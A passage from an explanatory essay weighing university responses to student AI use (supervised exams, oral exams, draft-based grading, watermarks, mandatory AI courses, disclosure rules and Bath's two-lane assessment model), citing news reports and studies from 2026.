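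Supporters of in-class writing usually talk about security, but Arzoumanidis (2026) argues in Dartmouth's student newspaper that it can restore trust, because a professor who has watched students write has no reason to suspect them. The argument is appealing, though trust that depends on watching people is an odd kind of trust.

Oral exams take a lot of time. Warner sometimes had more than 150 students at once, and examining 150 students for 20 minutes each would take 50 hours. *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026) describes an oral exam at New York University in which an AI agent asks the questions. This presumably saves time but makes the exam less of a conversation.

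Speaking well is also a skill of its own. Hurst (2026) warns in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* that examiners who mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026) similarly argue in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* that universities may reward confident speakers without teaching anyone to speak. Handwritten exams also disadvantage students who write slowly or rely on a spellchecker. Extra time and a laptop without internet access would help many of them, but someone has to arrange both.

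Supervision keeps out most outside help, though Svrluga mentions glasses with built-in cameras and AI that can pass answers to the wearer. It is less clear that exams make students learn more. Sylvia Kuo, another economist at Brown, told the student newspaper that her exam scores had fallen in the past year although the content was roughly the same. Students may have been learning less from their homework, which her exams would have revealed but not prevented.

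An exam also cannot test everything an essay does. A three-hour exam leaves no time for a student to spend weeks in an archive, discover that her argument is wrong and start again. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) objects that "going analogue" is a poor test of students' skills. That is a reason to keep some long assignments, though they are still hard to grade fairly.

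### Marking drafts and the writing process

Goldbach, writing in Newsweek in November, wants to keep the long essay and grade how students produce it. A student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves a series of drafts, and the argument may collapse in one of them. "That sequence is the learning," he writes. He also criticises oral exams for favouring people who think quickly over those who think slowly and write well.

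Goldbach's company, Mentafy, sells software for this, so he would profit if universities took his advice. Newsweek discloses the connection at the end of the article. His argument could still be right, and in 2022 Warner, who had no such software to sell, also recommended grading the process. But Goldbach cites no trial in which marking drafts reduced cheating or improved students' writing.

He claims that a history of drafts is the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. That may be true, but a student can fake one by asking a chatbot for a clumsy first draft and three better ones, then typing them out over several evenings. This takes more work than pasting in a finished essay but much less than writing one. A conversation about the drafts would be harder to fake, which is why Warner wanted to talk to each student, but finding the time is again a problem.

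Goldbach says the record should serve as evidence, "not as surveillance". Students may not notice the difference if software logs when they type, delete and paste. A student who drafts on paper, or who dictates because she cannot type, would also leave a record that looks suspicious. Illingworth (2026) read the policies of 96 British institutions for *What UK university AI policies actually do* and concluded that most "promise critical thinking but deliver audit trails". This is one scholar's reading of the policies, and it does not show how lecturers apply them.

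Ofgang (2026), a writing professor, argues in *4 Steps To Prevent AI Writing Schools and Universities Should Take* that colleges have given up on prevention too early. He wants AI companies to add watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that software can recognise. A watermark could be better evidence than a detector's estimate, but every major company would have to use one, and students could still use a downloadable model without one or rewrite the text to remove the pattern.

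### Compulsory courses

Agnes Scott College, a women's college near Atlanta, tries to persuade students to do the work themselves. Since autumn 2026, new students have spent two weeks of a compulsory seven-week course on AI. For *‘Question of our time’*, Armesto (2026) watched a class compare study methods such as flash cards and rereading, and then discuss how AI might help or hurt their learning. Students also learn how the software works, the ethics of using it, and when the college allows it.

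Other colleges in Georgia require less, and what they make compulsory varies widely. Georgia Southern University requires a 90-minute online course, which is unlikely to change how anyone studies. Georgia Tech and Georgia Gwinnett College have added AI to compulsory computing classes.

The case for such courses is that no university can supervise everything, so students need their own reasons to do the difficult part. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a similar view in a 40-page report that summer, writing that teachers should explain "why learning matters". Universities give up little to offer these courses, mainly teaching time and whatever the two weeks on AI replaced.

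The Agnes Scott course is too new to have results, and Shirky's experience suggests that advice alone may not be enough. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that some students felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time or seemed the safest way to a good grade. Those students already understand the risk, but a course could still help the ones who don't, and could at least tell everyone the rules.

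Lauren Klein, who teaches data science and English at Emory University, also wants students to learn how to learn. She bans devices from her classroom rather than relying on persuasion, and her students work with notebooks, pens and paper.

### Permitted use with disclosure

Many universities let students use AI for some purposes if they declare it. Loughborough University's *What UK Universities Tell Students About Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of guidance from 50 universities, warns that a university can have a policy that doesn't help students, who need to know which uses are allowed and what evidence to keep. Supporters of declared use hope that students will be open about AI if using it is not automatically an offence, and that lecturers can then tell help with grammar from a generated essay.

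Declaring AI use can be risky for students, though. Students in IHE's *Student Advisory Board AI Project Report* sometimes had to declare it without knowing how it would affect their marks. McVitty writes that students worry about declaring AI use and suspect that classmates gain from hiding it. But Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reports that England's exams regulator has warned that school pupils who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A level, the qualifications they take at about 16 and 18.

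The threat may frighten conscientious pupils more than determined cheats. If a university usually cannot tell whether a student followed its rules, it cannot tell whether her declaration is complete either. Disclosure helps with teaching, because a lecturer can discuss how the student used AI, but it does little to prevent cheating on graded work.

Some universities have responded to this weakness with a simpler division. Wonkhe (2026), drawing on interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities, describes a shift from "traffic light" rules, which sort assignments by how much AI they allow, to "open" and "closed" assessments. The amber category, which allows some AI use, is the hardest to enforce because a lecturer who allows AI for an outline but not for sentences cannot tell from the essay whether a student followed that rule.

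The University of Bath has a "two lane model". An assessment either takes place in a closed setting without AI, or its designers assume that students will use it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say the model has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but they give no figures. Its advantage is that lecturers do not have to enforce a rule they cannot check.

Under this model, the hypothetical student's history lecturer would have to decide what he wants to assess before he sets the essay. To assess her writing, he would have her write in a supervised room. If she writes at home, he would assume that ChatGPT may have improved the prose and give credit for something else, such as how well she defends her claim about bread prices when he questions her.

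A student who prefers to write every word herself would still compete with classmates who do not. In research by Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), one student described putting a lot of effort into a piece of work, then asking friends how long theirs had taken and being told four minutes.
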